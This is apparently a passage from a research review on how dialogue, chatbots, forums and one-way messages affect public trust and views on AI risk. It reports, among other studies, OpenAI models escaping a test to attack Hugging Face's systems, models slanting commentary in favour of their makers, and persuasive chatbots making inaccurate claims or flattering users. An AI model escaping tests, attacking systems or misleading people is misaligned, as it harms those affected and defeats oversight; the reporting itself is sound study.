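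The two groups didn't read exactly the same content. Brand and Stafford report that people with the full list spent longer reading than people with the chatbot, and that chatbot users tended to pick the arguments on which they were most negative about GM food. So choosing may have saved people time by letting them go straight to their own doubts, even though it didn't persuade them more.

In an earlier experiment in France, several of the same researchers had found that a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines did work better than ordinary text. After people used it for about five minutes, the share who didn't intend to get vaccinated fell from 36% to 29%. But the text was only 90 words from a government website, so the chatbot gave people far more to read. The chatbot also offered an answer to "why should I trust you?", while the text didn't say who had written it.

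Brand and Stafford removed these differences. In May 2021 they recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against COVID-19 vaccines or neutral about them. They turned the French material into 20 short dialogues of 200 to 500 words, on topics such as safety and whether scientists had rushed the work. Each participant read four. Half chose their own, and a computer picked at random for the rest. Both groups first read who the researchers were and that they had no links to drug companies.

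The share of people who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 54% to 47% among those who chose their dialogues, and from 53% to 42% among those given random ones. This small difference could easily be due to chance. The likely effect of choosing ranges from a 43% reduction in the odds of becoming more willing to get vaccinated to an increase of about 15%, so a large benefit is improbable. People who chose their dialogues didn't find the experience more engaging either.

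This is good evidence that choice alone adds little, but it doesn't show that answering people's doubts is unimportant. The researchers wrote all 20 dialogues about common worries, so even a random one would often have dealt with a worry the reader had. Everybody read dialogues, so we can't tell how much opinion would have moved without them. People who answer the same questions twice within a few minutes may also guess which change the researchers hope for.

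Brand and Stafford suggest that the French chatbot may have done better simply because it gave more information, and that openness about who is speaking may also have helped. They admit that the effect of openness needs testing, since both of their groups read the same statement about the researchers.

Neither the French nor the British participants could type their own questions, so these experiments tested menus more than conversations. That was typical until recently. *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, a 2023 review, found six vaccine chatbots, only one of which could compose its own replies. Newer language models can respond to whatever a person writes. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people in which GPT-4 talked participants out of conspiracy theories in most of the eight versions of the conversation that the researchers tried. Most of the conversational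 features they varied therefore don't seem essential to the effect.

### A chat that nobody took part in

A German experiment appears at first to show that dialogue raises trust. For *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues asked 1,059 people in February 2024 to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants then read information about it from either a scientist called Professor Schmidt or a chatbot called ChatAI. Half of each group saw a "static" presentation and half saw a "dynamic" one, with the same information in all four versions.

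Participants rated the source on the Muenster inventory, which Hendriks helped develop. The scientist scored 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11, a *d* of about 0.5. Participants also found the information more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96, a *d* of about 0.3). Dynamic presentation made either source seem more trustworthy and objective, and the information more credible. It raised objectivity ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

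However, the "dynamic" version was only a prewritten chat that appeared bit by bit, with typing indicators. The static version showed everything at once, under headings. No participant asked a question or received a personal answer. The experiment therefore shows that the appearance of conversation can raise trust, but it did not test whether actual dialogue does.

The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the unfolding chat to seem less objective. They suggest that quick replies look spontaneous, because the speaker has little time to prepare something misleading, and that people are used to conversations and tend to believe what they hear in them. Headings may also have made the static version look like a brochure. Few people have strong feelings about nanoparticles in sunscreen, so the effect may be weaker on subjects where they already distrust the speaker.

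This finding makes other studies harder to interpret. If people who chat with a scientist end up trusting her more than people who read her article, part of the difference may come from the conversational format itself. Researchers could test this by adding a third group that watches someone else's conversation. That comparison would also be useful because at most public meetings a few people ask questions and everyone else listens.

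### Stories at the front door

Kalla and Broockman tested whether it matters how a speaker treats people. Before the American elections of 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California visited voters to talk about immigrants living in the country illegally. The researchers randomly assigned each voter to one of three conversations:

- In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion without judging it, talked about immigrants they knew, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies.
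- The short version left out the exchange of stories but kept the corrections and arguments.
- For comparison, some voters had a one-minute chat about an unrelated subject.

Canvassers reached 2,374 voters, who then answered surveys that seemed unconnected to the visit, the last of them three to six months later. Averaged over the surveys, the full version improved attitudes to immigrants by *d* = 0.08 compared with the unrelated chat. The short version had an effect of 0.02, which could be chance. These figures include people who ended the conversation almost at once. Among those who stayed long enough to give their opinion, the estimates are 0.12 for the full version and 0.03 for the short one.

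The effect of 0.08 was small, but it lasted for months on a subject where people rarely change their minds. The share of welcoming policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

This fits the idea that respect is what matters, because the same arguments achieved almost nothing without the stories. But the full conversation was also longer (11 minutes on average, compared with 5), and the stories told voters things about immigrants that the short version didn't. Either difference might help explain the result. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the extra six minutes with something else would only have introduced another difference, and that a longer conversation did no better in their second experiment, which was about transgender people.

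In that second experiment, some canvassers showed voters a video of other people's stories, and others showed the video and also exchanged stories with the voter. Both versions had an effect of 0.08, so hearing a story was enough without voters telling their own. A follow-up, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), separated three ways of using stories and attributed the effect to "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the other group's experiences. A film or an article can provide that. Respectful listening may still be necessary to make people willing to hear the story, but these experiments didn't vary listening on its own.

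It is also unclear how the method would apply to technology. The canvassers wanted voters to feel more warmly about a group of people. An AI researcher who talks about what frightened her at work might seem more human to her audience, but they would still have to decide whether she was right.

### Britain's GM Nation? debate

None of these experiments gave participants any influence over a decision. Evidence on the effect of such influence has to come from real exercises, which are much harder to interpret. A well-known example is GM Nation?, a public debate the British government sponsored in 2003 while deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially.

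According to Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, the debate was meant to be innovative and deliberative, and to inform the government about what people thought, "particularly at the grass roots level". *The origins of the debate*, a chapter on its background, mentions that officials were also preoccupied with regaining public confidence after failures such as the spread of BSE, or mad cow disease.

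The answers were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops and food. According to the official report, as quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food. But anyone could take part, and people with strong opinions are the most likely to attend a meeting about crops.

Independent researchers followed the debate for a year and then ran their own survey. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes face-to-face interviews with 1,363 people chosen to match the population. Of these, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) gives the researchers' conclusion that the debate was an important experiment but fell short of its potential and exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling. The questions differed, so the gap between 54% and 36% isn't an exact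 measure of the exaggeration. The debate did broadly reflect people's concerns. In the survey, 85% thought scientists knew too little about the long-term effects on health, although more than four in ten also expected benefits for consumers or the environment.

The organisers had anticipated that volunteers would be unrepresentative, so they held separate "Narrow But Deep" discussions with people who resembled the general population and hadn't joined the open debate. As these people became more involved and learned more about GM, their attitudes hardened against it. According to the deficit model, learning more should have reassured them.

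The results from the "Narrow But Deep" groups can't establish that dialogue turned participants against GM. Participants talked to one another and also looked for information, and either could have changed their minds, as could the news. Teaching material from the Open University notes that the organisers presented the groups as a control group, but a real control group would have had no discussions. The material also discusses a letter to *Nature* in which Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend criticised the debate's conclusions.

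Harder attitudes are not necessarily a failure either, unless the government hoped to win people over. If people look into a technology and decide they don't want it, a government that asked for their views has learned something useful.

GM Nation? was an unpromising test of whether having a say builds trust, because it was meant to inform the government's decision and nothing bound ministers to follow the result. FoodNavigator reported that by February 2004 the government apparently intended to approve GM products. Someone who had given up an evening to object could reasonably have trusted ministers less than if ministers had never asked. In the survey, 79% agreed that organisations separate from government should regulate GM food. That doesn't suggest much confidence in ministers, but without an earlier measurement we can't say whether the debate raised or lowered it.

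*Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports trials in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore that compared people who used a vaccine chatbot with people who didn't. Confidence or acceptance rose in some groups, but acceptance seemed to fall among some parents in Hong Kong. Because the comparison groups had no chatbot, the trials can't show whether the format or the information caused any such fall.

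### Knowledge, attitudes and trust in the speaker

Supporters of explanation and supporters of dialogue both tend to conflate what an audience learns, how it feels about the technology, and how much it trusts the speaker. The deficit model assumes that learning leads to the other two. The surveys behind it show a weak link between knowledge and attitudes, and they can't show much about trust in a speaker. Sturgis and colleagues, for example, measured attitudes by asking whether scientists' work benefits people and whether science will improve life for the next generation. Someone could answer yes to both and still think that scientists hide bad news.

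Brand and Stafford measured attitudes to vaccines with five statements, one of which was "I think we can trust those who produce COVID-19 vaccines". The others covered safety, effectiveness, speed of development and the importance of vaccination. Their main result combines all five, so "more positive attitudes" could mean that people felt better about the vaccine but distrusted its makers as much as before. Brand and Stafford didn't measure trust in the two researchers who had written the dialogues. Kalla and Broockman's main results likewise concern voters' views of immigrants and transgender people, not whether voters trusted the canvassers.

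Of these experiments, only the German one set out to measure trust in the speaker and belief in the information separately, but participants may not have distinguished between them. Perceived objectivity of the source strongly predicted both, with standardised coefficients of about 0.85. Perceived objectivity may produce trust, as Greussing and colleagues propose, or participants may have formed one general impression and answered every scale accordingly.

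The difference between these outcomes matters more for warnings than for reassurances. The chatbots about vaccines and GM food were meant to make people feel better about a technology, so researchers counted a friendlier attitude as success. But if Anthropic holds a meeting about the dangers of AI, it gets its message across when the audience leaves more worried. Researchers who surveyed only trust would count the meeting as a success even if the warning failed and people left liking the speaker but no more worried than before.

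## Dialogue about AI risk in public events, forums and chatbots

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Many of them answered the same questions before and after the lecture. This was one of the few times anyone has measured how a live discussion of this risk changes people's beliefs about it.

### The Harvard event

The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better able to understand human goals than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from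 human writing. The audience asked questions for about the last 13 minutes.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and 89 of them could be matched across the two surveys. Their mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The median rose further, from 50% to 70%, but a median calculated this way can only jump from one range to another. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

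| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The ten self-described experts are too few to show that experts in general become less worried. Even if each had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did (0.78¹⁰). The trend across all the groups is much stronger evidence that newcomers moved most, but people rated their familiarity only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they had known beforehand.

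The trend also suggests that new arguments caused much of the change in views. All participants experienced the same format, but the arguments were new to only some of them. If the conversation itself had changed people's views, we might expect well-informed participants to have shifted more than they did.

The study can't show that dialogue works better than explanation, because no participants got explanation alone. To find out what the conversation added, the researchers would have needed a second group who heard only the 13-minute talk, or who read the same arguments and objections in print. They also had no control group to show how much answers change when people just fill in the survey twice. Most attendees watched the dialogue without asking a question.

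The audience was also unusual, since people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who agreed with the same sentence in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who left early were the least impressed, the average change would look too large. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in finding that the talk worked. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems, and add that attendees may have felt some pressure to report more worry after an hour of hearing that they should.

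All the questions were about the danger, not trust. The attendees may have come to trust Soares more, or they may have found him overconfident but his argument hard to answer. They may also have left trusting AI companies less, which would be a natural response to a speaker who thinks those companies could kill everyone.

### Deliberative forums on AI

Deliberative forums give ordinary people a larger part than lectures do. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes one well-known form, the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a representative sample and give them balanced reading. The participants discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. He now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run a series of these polls on AI with the AI developer Meta.

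In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys but didn't take part in the discussions, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024). A year later, nearly 900 people in five other countries discussed AI agents, with 1,033 in the control groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes that forum's design. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on that last forum (2026) compares all three and is the source of the table.

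| Forum | Country | Thought AI had a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| 2023 | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

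Participants became more positive about AI in every country, whereas people in the "Narrow But Deep" groups of Britain's GM debate had become more opposed to GM crops as they learned more. But the table compares participants only with their own earlier answers, so the discussion may not be the only reason for the change. Some may have come to like AI better from using chatbots, whether or not they learned anything from the discussion. In the United States, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys in 2023, and it rose in the other three countries too.

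Chang and colleagues compared how opinions on the policy proposals changed among participants and control groups, and found 30 statistically significant differences across the four countries. With about 150 comparisons, chance alone would produce about eight, so the forum probably did change some views. The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, compared with 74% of the control group. Participants became more positive about AI over the weekend, but the largest change in both Brazil and the United States was against letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them.

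These forums provide little evidence about how people respond to warnings, because none of them was about AI escaping human control. Participants discussed whether chatbots should be humanlike, what data they may use and when smart glasses may record. Feeling better about AI after such a discussion therefore doesn't mean that people have considered Amodei's fears and rejected them.

### Whether sponsorship affected trust

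People might trust the forum less because Meta was involved, as they did with studies that involved Kellogg's. Or they might trust Meta more because it had asked for their opinion, and the organisers hoped for something like this. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined the lab in another forum, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Fishkin said in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, which announced the results, that by involving the public "we're building trust". Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* also mentions trust and legitimacy among the aims.

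The main findings of these forums don't include trust in the sponsor. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* has a heading on building trust, but under it the company reports only that participants' discussions showed how much openness and education matter. Chang and colleagues report that the 2023 event ratings also covered Meta, but ratings given after the weekend can't show whether participants' opinions of the company changed.

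Participants valued the events. In 2023, people in all four countries rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10, and in 2025, 87% of the Americans called the event valuable. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which designed and ran the 2023 forum with Meta's sponsorship, reports that participants wanted technology companies to hold more of these events. But these people had agreed to take part, and they could enjoy a discussion while distrusting the company behind it. One in five of the Americans in 2025 thought the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. This could reflect suspicion of Meta or of the AI that moderated the discussions. To tell which, we would need the same figure from a forum without a company sponsor.

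The closest proxy for trust in companies to manage the technology comes from the forum on glasses, where participants said whether companies should decide how people may use the glasses. For public places, support went from 23% to 24%, while opposition rose from 59% to 63%. For workplaces and schools, support rose from 23% to 34%, although half the participants were still opposed. For private settings, support stayed at 15%. Some of these changes occurred because many undecided participants had taken a side by the end. The weekend forum with Meta left American participants more positive about AI, but the results don't suggest that it made them want to leave these decisions to companies.

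The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab could test the effect of sponsorship by running the same agenda twice, with and without a company's involvement. It has already held a poll for which it names no company partner. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms in October 2025. Meta's forums covered a different subject, so comparing the two sets of answers wouldn't isolate the effect of sponsorship.

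### Exercises that only collect opinions

AI companies also use the language of conversation for projects that are closer to surveys. Anthropic has interviewed 81,000 Claude users through Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for in-depth interviews on a large scale. The company describes these interviews and its YouGov survey of Americans as ways to get public input. Earlier, it worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to gather 1,000 people's views on the principles an AI should follow.

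The interviews are consultation by Rowe and Frewer's definitions, because people can't question Anthropic's engineers about the danger. Anthropic may learn a great deal about what its users want and fear, but the published results don't measure whether being interviewed changed anyone's mind. Claude users are also a poor sample for studying distrust of Anthropic, since people who strongly distrust a company are less likely to use its product.

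An interview could build trust if people feel that someone has listened to them. Anthropic could test this cheaply by asking a random half of its interviewees to rate their trust in the company before the interview and asking the rest afterward. A higher average rating among those asked afterward would be evidence that the interview raised trust.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes online exercises in which participants answered questions before and after taking part. After each exercise, a larger share of participants thought the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. People could gain this confidence in the public without trusting any company more.

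### AI conversations and static text

The largest experiments on conversation used AI as the persuader and British politics as the subject. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain talk with one of 19 language models that tried to change their opinion on one of 707 issues. Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points, or 41%, further than GPT-4o's message did. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

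This is the best evidence that conversation persuades more than text, but the conversations also took longer. They lasted nine minutes on average, whereas most people can read 200 words in about one. That left room for far more facts, which seem to matter a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues found that differences in the number of claims per conversation that a fact-checker could verify accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions of the AI they tested. When they told a model to focus on facts and evidence, it moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

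There was less evidence for other explanations of why conversation persuades people. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Models that followed the method of Kalla and Broockman's canvassers, who listened without judging and exchanged stories, persuaded people less than models with no particular strategy. Perhaps respect counts for less when it comes from a machine, which has no personal stories to exchange.

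By a rough estimate, the number of claims could explain some or all of conversation's advantage over text. Across the different strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. If every claim really had that effect, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the message to produce the 2.9-point gap. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, which would leave part of the gap unexplained. But that average includes small, weak models. The strongest models sometimes made more than 25 claims, so the number of claims might explain the whole gap for them.

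A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), kept the amount of conversation the same but cut the information. It compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations. The table shows how far each moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
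| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to replies of human length, it did as well as the coached debaters. Its conversations had as many turns as before, but the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12. Removing two thirds of the claims reduced the AI's effect by about 30%. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only 7.

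The limit changed the speed and length of replies as well as the number of claims, so the result doesn't prove that claims alone made the difference. It does show that having a conversation isn't enough to explain the AI's success. The evidence is clearer in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), where a chatbot that normally weakened belief in conspiracy theories had no effect when researchers told it to persuade without counterevidence.

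These studies kept the conversation but removed facts from it. To learn what interaction adds, researchers need to keep the facts and remove the conversation, for example by having a second group read transcripts of the first group's chats. The GM food experiment came close to this and found no clear advantage for the chatbot. Until someone runs the transcript version with a large sample, the 41% and 52% advantages are best read as the combined effect of talking, spending more time and receiving more information.

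Chatbots that make more factual claims can be less accurate. In the 2025 study, telling GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 study, whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. A company that used such a chatbot to warn about AI could persuade people with false statements and lose their trust only later, when somebody checked.

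The effects also faded. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither detectably affected a new donation about four and a half months later.

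Few people outside an experiment would argue with a chatbot about AI risk for ten minutes. In a study closer to ordinary use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, 2026), a chatbot argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. This moved opinion by only 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. A chatbot that mentions the dangers of AI in passing would probably change few minds.

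### When the chatbot works for the company

Claude and ChatGPT can already answer questions about Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company could deliver its warnings through its own chatbot. Unlike the speakers in the experiments above, the chatbot would belong to the company whose honesty is in question. If it played down the company's faults, it would confirm the suspicion that companies hide bad news.

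Some chatbots discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comments in 25 different ways. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers, while models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of doing so. For xAI the bias was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies. The bias shows up only across many answers, so a person talking to one chatbot would have little chance of noticing it.

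The bias need not be deliberate. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models they were a different model, and the models preferred the company that went with the new identity, even when the researchers had invented it. The favouritism also varies between models. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rated human-level AI as slightly more likely to come from language models when a post about it tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

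These studies tested what models write, not how people react to it, and they concern scandals more than dangers. A model could excuse its maker's billing errors and still be quite frank about the risk of losing control of AI, since the company itself is.

No published experiment seems to have had people question a company's chatbot about that company's risks and then measured their trust in the company. One of the few studies that come close, *Safety Nudges* (2026), had 45 people use chatbots with an added tool that warned them about risks during their conversations. Afterwards, their rating of how often chatbots answer correctly fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. However, the warnings came from the added tool, so users had no reason to see them as an admission by the company.

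In the very small study reported in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), students used privacy tools built into a chatbot. Afterwards, four of them said they distrusted chatbot companies with their data, which none of the four had said before. One thought that corporations "never have our best interests at heart". Four students' comments can't show what the public thinks, and without a control group we can't tell whether the tools caused the change. But the comments suggest that information about a product's risks can lead people to distrust its maker, even when it is meant to help them.

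Telling users about the company's interest might also weaken the warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label saying "this is an AI" did not change how far a chatbot moved people's opinions, but disclosing its intention to persuade reduced its influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning about AI persuasion had a similar effect. As with company-funded research, people seem to discount a message when they have reason to suspect the speaker's purpose.

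### Persuasion without trust

There is good reason to think that persuasion and trust don't rise together, so the large persuasion trials probably can't stand in for the missing trial on trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with a chatbot that flattered its users. A label disclosing the flattery lowered users' trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and made them less keen to use it again, but barely changed their willingness to take its advice.

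People may also trust a speaker less for disagreeing with them. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that people rated a balanced chatbot 5.49 for trust and one that argued against them 4.56. A chatbot that warns someone who thinks AI is harmless has to argue against them, so it might seem less trustworthy to them even if it makes them more worried.

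Someone who finds Claude fair and well informed may still think that Anthropic should not be building it. If Claude candidly explained why Anthropic might fail to control future models, the user might admire the company's honesty, or might decide that no honest company would keep building them. The trials of AI persuasion suggest that a long conversation full of facts would be good at convincing people of the danger, but they don't show which conclusion people would draw about Anthropic.

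## Examples, uncertainty and wording in one-way risk messages

Most warnings about AI still reach people as essays, headlines or video clips, with no chance to reply. The writer or speaker has to decide whether to describe a real event, how to express doubts, and whether to mention what critics say.

### A real incident in place of famous names

In the summer of 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, using dial tests. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while listening to a script, which shows researchers which sentences win them over.

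The script for 28 and 29 July cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which failed to convince conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. For 13 and 20 August, the firm replaced the three names with the story of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booth (2026) describes the attack in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flawed software when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face's systems, causing limited immediate damage. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, which OpenAI revealed on 21 July.

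Engagious reported that with the new script, participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Most had not heard of the attack before, and many were horrified.

The incident might persuade people whom the executives did not, because listeners can accept that the attack took place without trusting anyone's judgement about the future. It is also hard to explain as publicity, since the victim reported it first and it embarrassed OpenAI.

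However, the evidence is thin. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, their dial scores or who paid for the research. The August script also differed from the July one in other ways, conceding that the dangers sound like science fiction and replacing the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with the argument that it is "dehumanizing". To measure the incident's effect, the firm would have had to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in that passage.

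A vivid example can also persuade people of more than it shows. The attack is strong evidence that AI models can escape a test and break into a real company, but much weaker evidence that they could kill everyone. Participants who heard about it brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and some may have relied on scenes from films to get from the first claim to the second.

In July, participants backed six policy proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

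### Messages that move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) looked for messages that would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and other advocacy and campaign organisations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

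Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high rating. Each person saw each of the 18 messages about three times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18).

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

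The ranking is relative, so it doesn't show that the messages about extinction had no effect. Someone who would sign a petition about any of the four messages shown still has to pick one as the least compelling. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single badly written one can lower the theme's score. This happened to mental health, which would have scored about average without one low-scoring message about an AI therapist.

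People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

Above all, how strongly a message moves people doesn't show how far they believe it. A parent might think extinction quite likely and still pick the message about children, because a petition on chatbots for teenagers seems more useful. Agreement doesn't guarantee action either, as the poll of June 2026 suggested. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* surveyed American voters on public figures' statements about AI. It found that 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI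 is a moral obligation, while 31% disagreed. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite. These answers don't show what voters would do about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to things they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

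The first reason is doubtful. A meta-analysis of 127 papers, cited in a study of health warnings discussed below, found that frightening messages generally work, and work better when they tell people how to respond to the danger. The participants in the dial tests also seem to have rejected the July warnings because they found them implausible, not because they couldn't bear to think about them. Noah Wilson reports a pilot experiment in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 21% said they were much more concerned. This is weak evidence, because asking people whether they have become more concerned encourages them to say yes, but it doesn't suggest that people shut the subject out.

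The third reason has more support. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no interest in "AI regulation" in Google searches until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. In 2023, the heads of three AI companies had signed a statement on extinction, but it caused no comparable rise in searches. Like the attack on Hugging Face, the death was a specific event, and any parent could imagine it.

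The ranking may be out of date. The researchers tested their messages nine months before the attack, and by October 2026, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), urgent concern about losing control of AI had suddenly become part of the national conversation. In a new survey, a message about extinction that began with a real incident might no longer come last.

### Putting a number on the danger

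People who warn of disaster have to decide how to talk about what they don't know. Scientists often fear that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent, while advocates of openness hope it makes them look honest. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested both ideas in four online experiments with 4,249 people.

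In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group saw the figure and a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower".

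On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order. The range therefore reduced trust in the figure only slightly and did not reduce trust in the writers, whereas the vague sentence reduced both.

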